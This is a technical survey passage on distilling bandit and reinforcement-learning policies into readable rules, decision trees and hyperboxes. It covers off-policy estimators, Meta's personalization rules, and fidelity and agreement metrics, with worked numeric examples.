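To extract a program, Baugh and colleagues first delete connections that make little or no difference to the policy. They then threshold the weights, setting small ones to 0 and all others to 6 or −6. After a second round of deletions, each remaining AND node is a clause. For a deterministic policy, they threshold both layers and get ordinary logical rules. For a policy with probabilities, they threshold only the AND layer and list the action probabilities for each combination of true and false clauses. For an epsilon-greedy version of the exercise app, this list could include a line such as "dry and inactive yesterday: walk 0.933, stretch 0.033, no message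 0.033", which a plain DNF cannot express.

The longer version of the paper, *Neural DNF-MT* (2025), gives average returns before and after extraction:

| Task | Type of program | Network | After extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, position visible | deterministic | −3.000 | −3.000 |
| Short corridor, only walls visible | probabilistic | −9.336 | −9.607 |
| Five-cell corridor, only walls visible | probabilistic | −14.212 | −15.358 |
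| Blackjack | probabilistic | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | probabilistic | 7.424 | 7.604 |
| Corridor with doors | deterministic | −8.000 | −8.000 |

(Probabilistic programs run slowly, so for those rows Baugh and colleagues tested the thresholded network, whose probabilities match the program's to three decimal places.)

These averages hide some failures. In Taxi, the average rose, but two of the ten extracted policies sometimes failed to deliver the passenger within 200 steps. In the corridor with doors, 6 of 32 training runs never learned to finish. Another run produced rules that could make two actions true at once, a defect also found in Seraj and colleagues' Iris formulas. The other 25 programs finished in the fewest possible steps.

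In Baugh and colleagues' Blackjack results, the network's preferred action differed from a reference strategy in 20.7% of states, and the program's differed in 27.9%. The program and the network must therefore disagree in at least 7% of states, though the paper does not report the actual rate.

Most of the damage comes from thresholding, because it makes large and small weights equal. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AND node with two weights of size 6 and three of size 2. The node is true when both of the heavily weighted literals are true and at least two of the other three are. Setting all five weights to size 6 would make the node require all five literals to be true. The paper's method replaces the node with three clauses, one for each pair of the less heavily weighted literals, which preserves its behaviour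 exactly.

This method lost less accuracy than thresholding on nine of ten classification datasets. On a mushroom dataset, the drop in F1 score, which combines precision and recall, shrank from 0.316 to 0.029. However, the OR layer still needs thresholding, and the time to split a node grows exponentially with its number of inputs. The experiments did not include learned policies.

Neural DNF-MT also lets people edit the policy, because its deterministic rules translate back into network weights of 6, −6 and 0. Baugh and colleagues changed the corridor task so that the agent had to operate the goal from the cell in front of it instead of stepping onto it. They edited one rule, added another and loaded the result into the network, which then finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed the changed task.

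A short rule can also be strange. One rule in the corridor program amounts to "move forward if there is a wall in the top right corner of the view". This works in that corridor, whose layout never changes, but a person checking the policy would want to know that it depends on this cue.

### Explanations in ordinary language

A language model can turn rules or weights into sentences that more people will read, but those sentences can be fluent and still describe the policy wrongly. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils the policy into a decision tree and bases the explanation on the tree, so wherever the tree differs from the policy, the explanation can be wrong too.

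Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, go in the opposite direction and turn explanations into rules that a program can test. One of their systems adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas. When a user asks "When will you uptilt?", the method works as follows:

1. A language model turns the question into a database query, which retrieves recorded decisions of that kind.
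2. A program converts each number into a level, such as "low" or "medium", and groups similar records by clustering.
3. In each group, it keeps the levels that the most frequent records have in common. These form a condition.
4. A fixed template writes the conditions out as a sentence, joined by "OR".
5. To test the explanation, the program gathers the conditions for every action and gives each one a weight, such as how often the agent took that action when the condition held. It then adds up the weights of the matching conditions and picks the action with the highest total.

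If no condition matches, the program uses the nearest one. The language model does not write the explanation. Terra and colleagues tried using three models to write it and found that the models left out some information and misreported some.

The weights in step 5 are necessary because the same condition can appear under several actions, so the sentences alone may recommend two actions at once.

For the antennas, Terra and colleagues compared several sets of rules with the original agent, including rules from an older method called Autonomous Policy Explanation (APE):

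| Policy | Agreement with the agent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 11.08 |
| Two levels per feature | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| APE, two levels per feature | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| Six levels, thresholds tuned for fidelity | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| Six levels, untuned | 78.9% | 9.94 |

Of the four sets of rules, the one that agreed least with the agent earned the most reward, 98% of what the agent earned. It would be the best replacement for the agent, even though it describes the agent's choices least accurately.

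On MountainCar, a standard control task, the best rules matched the agent's action in 93.7% of steps and could complete the task in some episodes. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, agreement averaged 73% but the rules reached only 17% of the top score, since a few wrong moves can end the episode. In a bandit problem, a wrong choice would normally lose only that round's reward. All the agreement figures are probably somewhat too high, because Terra and colleagues measured them on the same records they used to build the explanations.

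*Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits* (Tanković and Šajina, 2025) uses a language model to explain a prototype bandit that chooses which coupons to show members of a retail scheme. For each product category, a logistic regression predicts whether the member will save ("clip") a coupon for use. Its features include the time since the last purchase relative to the member's usual cycle, brand loyalty, season and the value of the offer. The system explores by drawing a random score around each predicted probability. It also stores how each member's weights change over time, which the language model turns into a profile.

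The sample profile describes a "brand-loyal, non-seasonal member" who clips coupons when it is time to restock. This is easier to read than a graph of seven or eight weights. But Tanković and Šajina report no test of whether the profile is faithful to the model. They also did not compare the bandit with standard methods or study how people understand the explanations, and they list both as future work.

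The profile describes brand loyalty as especially important when the last purchase was recent, which looks doubtful. The model adds up its weighted features, and no listed feature combines loyalty with the time since the last purchase, so loyalty shifts the log-odds of clipping by the same amount however long that time is. The language model may have inferred the connection from how the weights changed, or it may have generated a plausible explanation of shoppers' behavior without that basis.

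Terra and colleagues' approach could help settle such questions. Someone could rewrite the profile as rules, apply them to new offers and count how often they give the same coupon as the bandit's greedy choice. Writing the rules would first require adding numbers that are missing from the profile, such as the length of "a longer gap".

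## Learning rules from logged decisions

Distillation requires query access to the policy, and the resulting rule repeats the policy's mistakes. With a log of past decisions, a program can instead search for the rule that would have earned the most reward, whether or not it agrees with the old policy. This search is difficult because each record contains the reward of only the chosen arm.

### Estimating a rule's reward

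The *inverse-propensity estimate* uses only the records in which the logged arm is the one the rule would have chosen. It divides each of those rewards by the *propensity*, the probability with which the system played that arm. Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, start from this estimate. For rules $m$ and $n$ records with contexts $x_i$, arms $a_i$, rewards $r_i$ and propensities $p_i$, it is

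$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPW}}(m)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1[a_i=m(x_i)]\;r_i}{p_i}.$$

The division makes up for arms the system rarely played. If the app stays silent on one in four rainy days, each silent day counts four times, so it also represents the three days with a prompt.

Here are five records from an app with two arms, and the rule "if raining, no message; else walk":

| Context | Arm played | Propensity | Reward | Rule's arm | Contribution |
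|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, inactive yesterday | walk | 0.80 | 1 | walk | 1/0.80 = 1.25 |
| Dry, active yesterday | no message | 0.50 | 1 | walk | 0 |
| Rainy, inactive yesterday | no message | 0.25 | 1 | no message | 1/0.25 = 4.00 |
| Rainy, active yesterday | walk | 0.50 | 0 | no message | 0 |
| Dry, inactive yesterday | walk | 0.80 | 0 | walk | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5.25, so the estimate is 1.05 per round. The true average reward can't be that high, since no reward is larger than 1. The estimate is right on average over many logs, but the estimate from any one log can be far off, especially when a few records have small propensities. If the third record had been a failure, the estimate would have been 0.25.

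The method also relies on two assumptions. First, the system's choice must depend only on features in the log, which holds for a bandit that records its whole context. Second, every arm must have had a nonzero chance of being played in every context, which is not true of a log from a deterministic UCB bandit.

### Doubly robust scores

The inverse-propensity estimate learns nothing from records where the rule and the system chose differently. *Doubly robust* scores fill the gap with a reward model $\hat f$, then correct the model wherever the log has a real reward. The score of arm $a$ in record $i$ is

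$$\Gamma_i(a)=\hat f(x_i,a)+\frac{\mathbf 1[a_i=a]}{p_i}\big(r_i-\hat f(x_i,a)\big).$$

For an arm that the system did not play, the score is just the model's estimate. For the played arm, it adds the model's error divided by the propensity. With the reward estimates from the earlier two-arm example, the five records give:

| Context | Walk estimate | No-message estimate | Walk score | No-message score |
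|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, inactive yesterday | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Dry, active yesterday | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.50 |
| Rainy, inactive yesterday | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| Rainy, active yesterday | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Dry, inactive yesterday | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.30 |

A program evaluates a rule by averaging the scores of the arms the rule would choose. The rain rule gets $(1.10+0.48+2.50+0.50-0.15)/5=0.89$. "If active yesterday, no message; else walk" gets 0.61, and always walking gets 0.29. A single score can be negative or above 1, so we can infer little about a person from one score.

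With an accurate model, the doubly robust estimate is less noisy than the inverse-propensity estimate. On rainy days that follow an inactive day, the app sends no message a quarter of the time. Suppose that sending no message works half the time. The term for one such record then has a variance of 1.75 in the inverse-propensity estimate and 1.00 in the doubly robust estimate.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it converges to the right value if either the propensities or the reward model is correct. A bandit that logs its propensities supplies correct ones, so a bad reward model adds noise but no bias. Zhou and colleagues mostly consider the harder case in which both need estimating. They split the data into folds and fit the models for each fold on the other folds, so that no record influences its own estimate.

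Rules learned this way replace the old policy and may not explain its past decisions. The rule with the highest reward depends on the contexts and the rewards, but not on which policy produced the log. Given enough records and exploration, two apps with the same users but opposite policies would lead to the same rule. In the table, the app stayed silent on only a quarter of rainy days that followed an inactive day, whereas the rule is always silent on such days, which is the opposite of what the app usually did.

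### Exact search over shallow trees

Once every arm in every record has a score, learning a tree means finding the tree whose chosen arms have the highest total score. The usual greedy method, which adds one question at a time, can miss that tree. Suppose walk prompts work only on rainy days after activity and on dry days after rest. A question about weather or recent activity doesn't improve the choice by itself, so the greedy method has no basis for adding either one.

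An exact search tries every possible first question, finds the best subtree for each side, and keeps the question with the highest combined total. Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees*, write this as a recursion. If $R_d(N)$ is the highest total that a tree with $d$ levels of questions can reach on a set of records $N$, then

$$R_d(N)=\max_{s}\big[R_{d-1}(N_{\text{left}})+R_{d-1}(N_{\text{right}})\big],\qquad R_0(N)=\max_a\sum_{i\in N}\Gamma_i(a),$$

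where $s$ runs over all combinations of a feature and a threshold.

The R package policytree carries out this search. *Policy Learning with the polle package* (2022) prints one of its trees, for two numerical features C and L and the actions 0 and 1:

```
C <= -3.14?
├─ yes: L <= -1.67?
│       ├─ yes: 0
│       └─ no:  1
└─ no:  C <= -0.27?
        ├─ yes: 0
        └─ no:  1
```

As a DNF, action 1 is "(C ≤ −3.14 AND L > −1.67) OR C > −0.27".

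Zhou and colleagues tested the search on simulated data with ten features, of which two matter, and three arms. The noise was large, with a standard deviation of 2 when the best arm's average reward was never above 3. All the trees had two levels of questions. The table gives the average regret over 400 runs, compared with the best tree of that size:

| Scores and search | 1,000 records | 2,500 records |
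|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, exact | 0.128 | 0.039 |
| Doubly robust, greedy | 0.492 | 0.194 |
| Inverse-propensity, exact | 0.212 | 0.215 |
| Inverse-propensity, greedy | 0.516 | 0.483 |

Choosing arms at random had a regret of 0.868. The greedy search put the wrong feature at the root even when Zhou and colleagues gave it 10,000 records without noise.

Exact search with inverse-propensity scores did not improve with more data, probably because Zhou and colleagues estimated the propensities by logistic regression, which can't reproduce the curved regions in which the true propensities changed. A bandit log that records the propensities would remove that error, so doubly robust scores may have a smaller advantage there.

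Zhou and colleagues also prove that the regret of the exact doubly robust tree shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of records $n$ roughly halves it. This regret is relative to the best tree of the same depth, so it doesn't include any reward lost by limiting the depth.

They then applied the method to an experiment on 180,002 voters in Michigan, who received one of four letters or none before a primary election in 2006. The most effective letter showed people their neighbours' voting records and told them that the neighbours would see theirs. The doubly robust trees did about as well as sending that letter to everyone; turnout differed by 0.04 percentage points, which was not significant. One of these trees still splits on past voting, household size and year of birth. A reader could easily use those splits to build a theory about older voters or large households,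 even though the data show no reliable benefit from treating people differently.

### What exact search costs

For numerical features, the running time grows as $(np)^k$, where $n$ is the number of records, $p$ the number of features and $k$ the number of levels of questions. A third level can therefore multiply the time by many thousands. With yes-or-no features, the time is roughly proportional to $n$, because each feature allows only one split.

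Cussens and colleagues' package, fastpolicytree, makes the search much faster without changing its results. It skips splits that cannot improve on the best tree found so far. Suppose that tree has a total score of 50, and the best subtrees for a threshold of 150 steps have a total of 40. Raising the threshold to 160 moves three records to the other side. If the best and worst scores in each of those records differ by at most 2, the new total is at most 46, so the program does not search for the new subtrees. It also stores the subtrees it has solved and reuses them when the same splits in a different order lead to the same set of records, as with "raining, then active yesterday" and "active yesterday, then raining".

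| Data, with three levels of questions | policytree | fastpolicytree |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 records, 10 numerical features, 3 arms | 12.06 hours | 14.4 minutes |
| 10,000 records, 60 yes-or-no features, 2 arms | 40.9 minutes | 5.5 seconds |

The older package has an option to try only every tenth split point, but the tree it finds may then not be the best one. Cussens and colleagues found that this option caused no measurable loss of reward with 10,000 records or more. But on 100,000 records with 30 numerical features and three arms, the older package took 8.4 hours to find a two-level tree even with this option, while fastpolicytree found the best one in 2.3 hours.

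Binarization would help more than either, because a program can add up the scores of all records with the same bits and treat them as one record. Twelve yes-or-no features, for example, allow at most 4,096 different contexts, however long the log is. Binarization does introduce some encoding error.

Other recent work keeps the exact search but changes its aim. For example, *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* adapts policy trees to fairness requirements.

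### Logs from a bandit that keeps adapting

The guarantee of Zhou and colleagues assumes independent records, as from a policy that stays fixed. A bandit's propensities depend on earlier rewards, and they shrink for arms that have done badly. Zhan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, work out what this costs. If the bandit plays every arm with a probability of at least $g_t$ in round $t$, then in the worst case the regret of any learned policy is at least of the order

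$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t}},$$

where $D$ measures how rich the class of rules is. With constant exploration this is the usual $1/\sqrt T$. If $g_t$ falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the bound shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes sixteen times as many records instead of four. If $g_t$ falls faster than $1/t$, some problems stay unsolvable however long the log gets. A bandit that stops exploring early may be earning well, but its log becomes a poor source of rules.

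Their method takes a weighted average of doubly robust scores across rounds, and the best weights are proportional to $g_t$. Later rounds get less weight because small propensities make their scores noisier. The reward model for each round must use only data from earlier rounds, which keeps the scores unbiased even though the bandit adapted to its own data. In their experiments with trees, the method could still find a near-optimal policy when the bandit had used a wrong reward model and rarely played the good arms.

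Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022) tried this sequence on real people in *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*. A bandit used each participant's survey answers to choose a charity to show them, and the reward was how the participant felt about donating to it. The researchers then learned a shallow tree from the log. Greenpeace was the best single charity to show everyone. Compared with showing Greenpeace, showing Planned Parenthood to liberals raised their average response by 7.2%, and showing the National Rifle Association to conservatives raised theirs by 2.6%. The only group with a strong preference for another charity was people who felt strongly about the right to bear arms.

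Before the main experiment, Athey and colleagues ran simulations based on pilot data, in which standard bandits produced worse logs for learning a policy than choosing charities uniformly at random. Two variants of Thompson sampling designed for policy learning did no better than uniform choice either. They suspect that such algorithms drop arms too quickly. They therefore used a bandit with a slowly falling minimum probability for each arm, and learned the final policy only from the arms that the bandit had favoured most. In later simulations, this approach produced policies only about 1% better than uniform assignment did, but participants had substantially better outcomes during data collection.

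The bandit in this experiment set its probabilities by fitting trees to many resamples of the data and combining their choices, so the final tree would be a poor guide to why a particular person saw Greenpeace midway through the experiment.

### Searching for a union of boxes

*Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search* (Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel, 2022) learns a DNF directly for problems with two arms. A *hyperbox* is a set of intervals, one per feature, such as "between 150 and 499 steps AND between 6 and 9 in the evening". A context is inside the box if every feature is in its interval, so each box is a clause. The rule plays one arm if the context is inside at least one box and the other arm otherwise. The user sets the maximum number of boxes, $M$, but doesn't have to choose thresholds in advance, because the search takes the interval endpoints from the data.

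The method turns learning from rewards into a weighted classification problem. For rewards, its inverse-propensity version minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{r_i}{p_i}\,\mathbf 1[a_i\neq m(x_i)],$$

so disagreeing with a record costs its reward divided by its propensity. In the five records above, the possible costs add up to 7.25. The rain rule disagrees with the second record, at a cost of 2, and with the fourth, which costs nothing. That leaves 5.25, the same total as before. Tschernutter and colleagues also define a doubly robust version, which did best in their tests.

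With $n$ records there can be up to $2^n$ candidate boxes, far too many to list. The algorithm therefore works with a small set:

1. It solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which it may use fractions of a box.
2. It searches for a new box that would improve the solution, and adds it.
3. It repeats these steps until no such box exists.
4. If the solution still contains fractions, it splits the problem in two, with one of those boxes forced in or forced out, and continues with each half.

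The algorithm finds the best possible set of boxes if it runs to the end. Finding a new box is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but with about 1,000 patients the search never reached the 180-second limit. Tschernutter and colleagues also stopped the algorithm after 50 rounds of splitting, so some of their results may fall short of the optimum.

They prove that enough boxes and data can approximate any measurable policy. Deep trees can do that too. For a fixed $M$, the estimation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

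In the main simulation, the correct arm depended on whether the product of four features was positive. Eight boxes can express this rule exactly, while a tree needs 16 leaves. The boxes had lower regret than decision lists, a tree method and a linear rule, and with larger $M$ they matched a neural network. The task is very hard for any learner that adds one condition at a time. The comparison did not include exact tree search, and every method had the true propensities and reward functions, which a real log would not contain.

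Tschernutter and colleagues also learned five boxes from a randomized trial of two HIV treatments in 1,056 patients. Nine of ten practitioners rated the rules as interpretable, and nine said they would consider using them.

### Rules from randomized experiments at Meta

The largest documented use of such rules is at Meta. *Interpretable Personalized Experimentation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which chooses the version of a product each person gets. Its data come from randomized experiments rather than a bandit. With three versions, everyone had a one-in-three chance of getting each, so the propensities were known, equal and never small.

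Meta's product teams already used black-box models of *heterogeneous treatment effects* (HTE), which predict how much each version would change each person's outcome. Wu and colleagues added one method to explain those models and several to replace them.

*Distill-HTE* is the explanation. It fits a decision tree to the model's predicted effects, with one tree for each new version compared with the existing one. A single tree covers several outcomes at once, such as engagement and loading time, by adding up the prediction errors for all of them. To make the trees more reliable, the system uses separate data for choosing the questions and for estimating the effects, removes leaves with too few people in either group, and shows confidence intervals. With more than two versions, a reader would have to combine several trees to find the best one, as with a bandit that has one reward tree per arm.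 So Wu and colleagues learn policies separately:

- *Distill-Policy* labels each person with the version that has the best predicted outcome and fits a classification tree to the labels, much like the distillation of a bandit's greedy choices.
- *Greedy search* grows a tree one level at a time, choosing the splits that most increase the total predicted outcome. It therefore takes account of how much each mistake costs.
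- *No-HTE* does without the black box and compares average outcomes between the randomized groups. Its greedy form makes a split only if both sides improve. Its iterative form finds the best segment, sets those people aside and repeats, which produces a decision list. If no split qualifies, everyone gets the version that is best on average.
- *GUIDE* joins two of these policies with a short tree on top, often a single question, that decides which policy applies to whom. One variant tries every such question and keeps the one with the highest inverse-propensity estimate. Another treats the policies as the arms of a bandit, assigns them to people at random and learns which works best where.

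They had first tried exact search, which took 2.5 hours on 100,000 records with 12 features and three versions. The time grew with the square of the number of records. Some of Meta's datasets have more than 100 million records, and with that growth, searching 100 million would take almost three centuries.

To compare the methods, Wu and colleagues used three public datasets for which they knew or had filled in the outcome of every treatment. The table shows regret relative to a black-box policy, so lower is better and 1 is as good as the black box:

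| Policy | IHDP (home visits to infants) | Synthetic A | Email marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single treatment for everyone | 0.36 | 46.88 | 1.04 |
| Distill-Policy | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| Greedy search | 0.77 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| Exact search | 0.87 | 1.45 | not run |
| No-HTE | 0.36 | 46.88 | 1.05 to 1.30 |
| GUIDE | 0.96 to 1.11 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 1.04 |

On Synthetic A, the black box had already achieved about 98% of what personalization could gain, so the rules' striking results there reflect an improvement in only the last 2%. Distill-Policy had to disagree with the black box to improve on it, since a perfect copy would have had a regret of 1.00. The small tree probably smoothed over errors in the black box's predictions.

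On the other two datasets, personalization hardly helped. In IHDP, giving everyone the same treatment beat the black box and nearly every set of rules. No-HTE found no worthwhile split, so it tied with uniform treatment. For the emails, the best rules did no better than sending everyone the same email. A team would not discover this from the rules alone, so it needs to compare any set of learned rules with the best single arm.

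Exact search performed worse than greedy search on Synthetic A, whereas Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in their simulation. As Wu and colleagues point out, exact search finds the best tree for a given set of estimates, but those estimates can be wrong.

Different methods can also produce conflicting rules from the same data. Wu and colleagues used records from a trial of the COVID drug remdesivir, with simulated outcomes. With Distill-HTE, they found a negative effect for patients who started the drug between 4.5 and 10.5 days after their first symptoms and had normal levels of two enzymes. Greedy search produced a rule that would give the drug to everyone who started within 11 days of their first symptoms, including those patients, and the No-HTE rule would give it to everyone.

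### The rules in use

A team at Meta was testing two page layouts that showed more media at once. The first raised the team's target metric, but only for some people. The second raised it overall but did too much damage to a metric the team had to protect. The learned rules gave the second layout to people who often viewed this kind of media and the first to people who seldom did. The team tested two sets of rules online and launched one, which delivered more than 80% of the organization's goal for the target metric without harming the protected one.

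The online tests were essential because the offline estimates couldn't separate the candidates. On the main metric, the existing layout scored 100 offline, the two sets of rules scored 100.9 and 100.8, and giving everyone the second layout scored 100.8. Each figure had a margin of 0.7.

Another team used Distill-HTE to examine a black-box policy that chose between three login screens before launching it. People who had recently failed to enter their password, or were using someone else's device, responded best to a screen offering a choice of login methods. Active app users did best with a one-click login, and people who mainly used the website did best with the traditional screen. The analysis also revealed that the system was recording one feature incorrectly during the experiment. The team fixed the error and launched the black-box policy, so the extracted rules helped find a fault even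 though they did not replace the policy. Wu and colleagues do not say which feature was affected or how the tree revealed the error.

Wu and colleagues also interviewed six potential users at Meta, including engineers, data scientists, project managers and marketers. All six preferred small trees or a bar chart of segments to plain text. The marketers and project managers preferred the bar chart to the trees, which they did not find intuitive. All six expected the analysis to help them understand the models, though the interviews did not test whether it did.

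Meta now runs Distill-HTE on every experiment that uses black-box personalization, and again whenever the model retrains. The replacement policies run as a few if-else statements, so they are easy to maintain and suit apps that must start quickly, but teams may have to refit them as users change.

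## Measuring fidelity and readability

Meta's teams judged their rules by results, which is the right test for rules that replace a policy. Rules that explain a policy must also match its choices and be readable.

*Fidelity* measures the match. For contexts drawn from a distribution $D$, it is the probability that the rules $m$ and the policy $\pi$ choose the same arm:

$$F_D(m,\pi)=P_{x\sim D}\big[m(x)=\pi(x)\big].$$

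Here $\pi(x)$ is the snapshot's greedy choice. A perfect score on a sample of contexts doesn't prove that the rules always match the policy. If the true disagreement rate is 1%, the rules will match the policy in all of 300 random contexts about 5% of the time.

### When one arm dominates

Suppose the exercise app sends no message in 950 of 1,000 rounds and a walk prompt in the other 50. The rule "never send a message" has 95% fidelity, although it misses all 50 walk prompts.

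*Per-arm fidelity* exposes the problem. For arm $a$, it is the share of the policy's choices of that arm that the rules reproduce:

$$F_a(m,\pi)=P\big[m(x)=a \mid \pi(x)=a\big].$$

The constant rule scores 100% for silence and 0% for prompts. Compare it with a set of rules that reproduces 40 of the 50 prompts but also sends 60 prompts in rounds where the policy stays silent:

| Rules | Fidelity | Silent rounds reproduced | Prompts reproduced | Share of the rules' prompts that the policy also sends |
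|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never send a message | 95% | 100% | 0% | – |
| Rules with some prompts | 93% | 93.7% | 80% | 40% |

The rules that sometimes call for a prompt have the lower fidelity, but they contain far more information about when the app sends one. They are unreliable for predicting prompts, however, because the last column shows that the policy sends none in most of the rounds where they call for one.

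A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for a dominant arm. It compares fidelity with $e$, the agreement that would occur if the rules and the policy each kept their usual mix of arms but chose independently:

$$\kappa=\frac{F-e}{1-e}.$$

For the constant rule, $e$ is 0.95 and kappa is 0. For the other rules, $e=0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.10=0.86$, so kappa is 0.5.

An extreme case comes from reinforcement learning, where Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, copied game-playing neural networks into trees and formulas. One Ms. Pac-Man network chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree is a single leaf that matches it perfectly. A RoadRunner network also chose only one action across 278,159 states. Qian et al. treat both results as uninformative, but these copies would have looked like the best in a table of fidelity scores alone.

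Estimating per-arm fidelity for a rare arm also requires a larger sample. With 1,000 random contexts, the estimate of 93% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, but the estimate of 80% for prompts is based on 50 contexts and has a margin of about 11 points. A program can keep drawing contexts until it has found enough prompts.

### Top-k agreement

When two arms have almost the same estimated reward, choosing the runner-up is a minor mistake. *Top-k agreement* allows for this by counting a match whenever the rules choose one of the policy's $k$ highest-ranked arms. Its usefulness depends on how many arms the policy uses. The exercise app has three arms, so any rule for it has a top-3 agreement of 100%.

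Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, report exact, top-3 and top-5 agreement for a reinforcement-learning policy. In their simulated grid of 14 substations, a neural network relieves overloaded lines by switching equipment between busbars, the connection points inside a substation. It has 219 possible actions. They recorded states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit and copied the network into a decision tree with 100 leaves and a forest of 100 much larger trees:

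| Copy | Nodes | Matches the network's top action | In its top 3 | In its top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 93.8% | 94.7% |

The forest's worse performance is surprising because it can represent much more complicated policies than the small tree. The labels may be responsible. For each state, Dmitruka and Freivalds sampled three actions from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with three different labels. They suggest that the forest smoothed over these conflicts while the small tree learned the most common actions. The forest's trees also average 954 leaves each, which makes it easier for them to fit random draws. Training both copies on the network's top action would test these explanations, and Dmitruka and Freivalds leave a comparison of label types to future work.

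The tree's near-perfect top-3 score is less impressive when one considers how little the action varies. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always chooses the same reconfiguration of substation 8. If it covers the same share of the test states, the other leaves can contribute at most 10.4 points of the tree's 78.3% agreement. A constant rule that always reconfigured substation 8 would therefore match the network in at least 67.9% of states, which is more than the forest managed. (This is an original calculation from their figures. It would fail if the leaf, which appears in a drawing of only the top three levels, splits again further down.)

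### From disagreements to lost reward

For a bandit whose contexts do not depend on earlier actions, the factor $2R_{\max}$ in Garrido-Merchán's bound can give way to $\Delta$, the largest difference between the true average rewards of two arms in the same context. The policy and the rules face the same contexts, and their rewards differ by at most $\Delta$ where they disagree and not at all elsewhere. Averaging over contexts gives

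$$\big|V(\pi)-V(m)\big|\le \Delta\,P\big[m(x)\ne\pi(x)\big]=\Delta\,(1-F_D),$$

where $D$ has to be the distribution of contexts that the rules will meet in use. The bound works in both directions. If the policy makes mistakes, rules that disagree with it can earn more, but no more than this amount.

In the app with 50 prompts per 1,000 rounds, suppose a prompt earns 0.30 more than silence in the rounds where the policy sends one. In the 60 rounds where only the rules send one, it earns 0.05 less than silence. If no other difference is larger than 0.30, the results are:

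| Rules | Fidelity | Largest possible value gap | Actual value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never send a message | 95% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Rules with some prompts | 93% | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The constant rule's gap equals its bound because all its mistakes occur where a mistake loses the most reward. The other rules have a larger bound but a smaller gap, so the bound can't be used to predict which of two sets of rules will earn more reward.

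A rule's value gap should be compared with the policy's gain over the best single arm. In this app, that gain is only 0.015 per round, and all of it comes from the 50 prompts. The constant rule never prompts, so its gap of 0.015 is the policy's entire benefit. The rules that send some prompts keep 60% of that benefit.

The bound does not carry over to reinforcement learning, where one different action can change every later state and errors can compound. Some of the differences between agreement and reward there are very large:

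| Reinforcement-learning task | Copy | Agreement with the network | Reward, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated moon landing | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Simulated moon landing | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |
| Power grid | Decision tree | 78.3% | 123.3% |
| Power grid | Random forest | 63.3% | 123.2% |

The moon-landing figures come from Qian and colleagues, who conclude that reward should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That order makes sense when the copy is meant to replace the original policy, but not when it is meant to explain it, because a copy that earns twice the reward is not behaving like the original. The network in that comparison was also one of their weaker ones, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

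An earlier version of the method had similar mismatches. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) described it in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. They used Shapley values to find states near the boundary between two actions, labelled each state with the action the network would take there, and fitted trees and formulas to the labelled states. A logistic regression for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its network in 82.9% of states but played badly. A tree for RoadRunner agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the network. Low fidelity is to be expected because this version uses only one boundary state for each pair of actions, which gave 36 training examples for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for RoadRunner. *ReShap* trains on every recorded state.

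On the power grid, the two copies differ by 15 points in agreement but earn almost identical rewards. Each kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for doing nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network had not finished learning and still chose partly at random, whereas the copies always make the same choice in the same state. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing the randomness rather than from using trees.

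Some risky behaviour also does not show up in the average reward. In one completed episode, the tree briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but a grid operator might not.

### Agreement near a cut-off

When a policy chooses which people get a limited treatment, the overlap between two selections is more informative than the number of matching decisions. Acharva and Yener (2026), in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints*, studied this kind of selection for one-shot treatment assignment. Using health data, they estimated how much each person would benefit from hypothetical changes in obesity, blood glucose or smoking history. The budget covered at most 70% of the people with the condition. They made the estimates with two complex models, a causal forest and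 a Bayesian causal forest, then trained decision trees and random forests to reproduce them.

Acharva and Yener measured overlap by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of people whom both policies select divided by the number whom at least one selects. The similarity between the copies and the original models ranged from 0.738 to 0.937. If both policies spend the whole budget, which covers 70% of people, they make the same decision for about 79% of people at the lower value and 95% at the higher. Selecting 70% of people at random would already give a similarity of about 0.54, so the lower value is less impressive than it looks.

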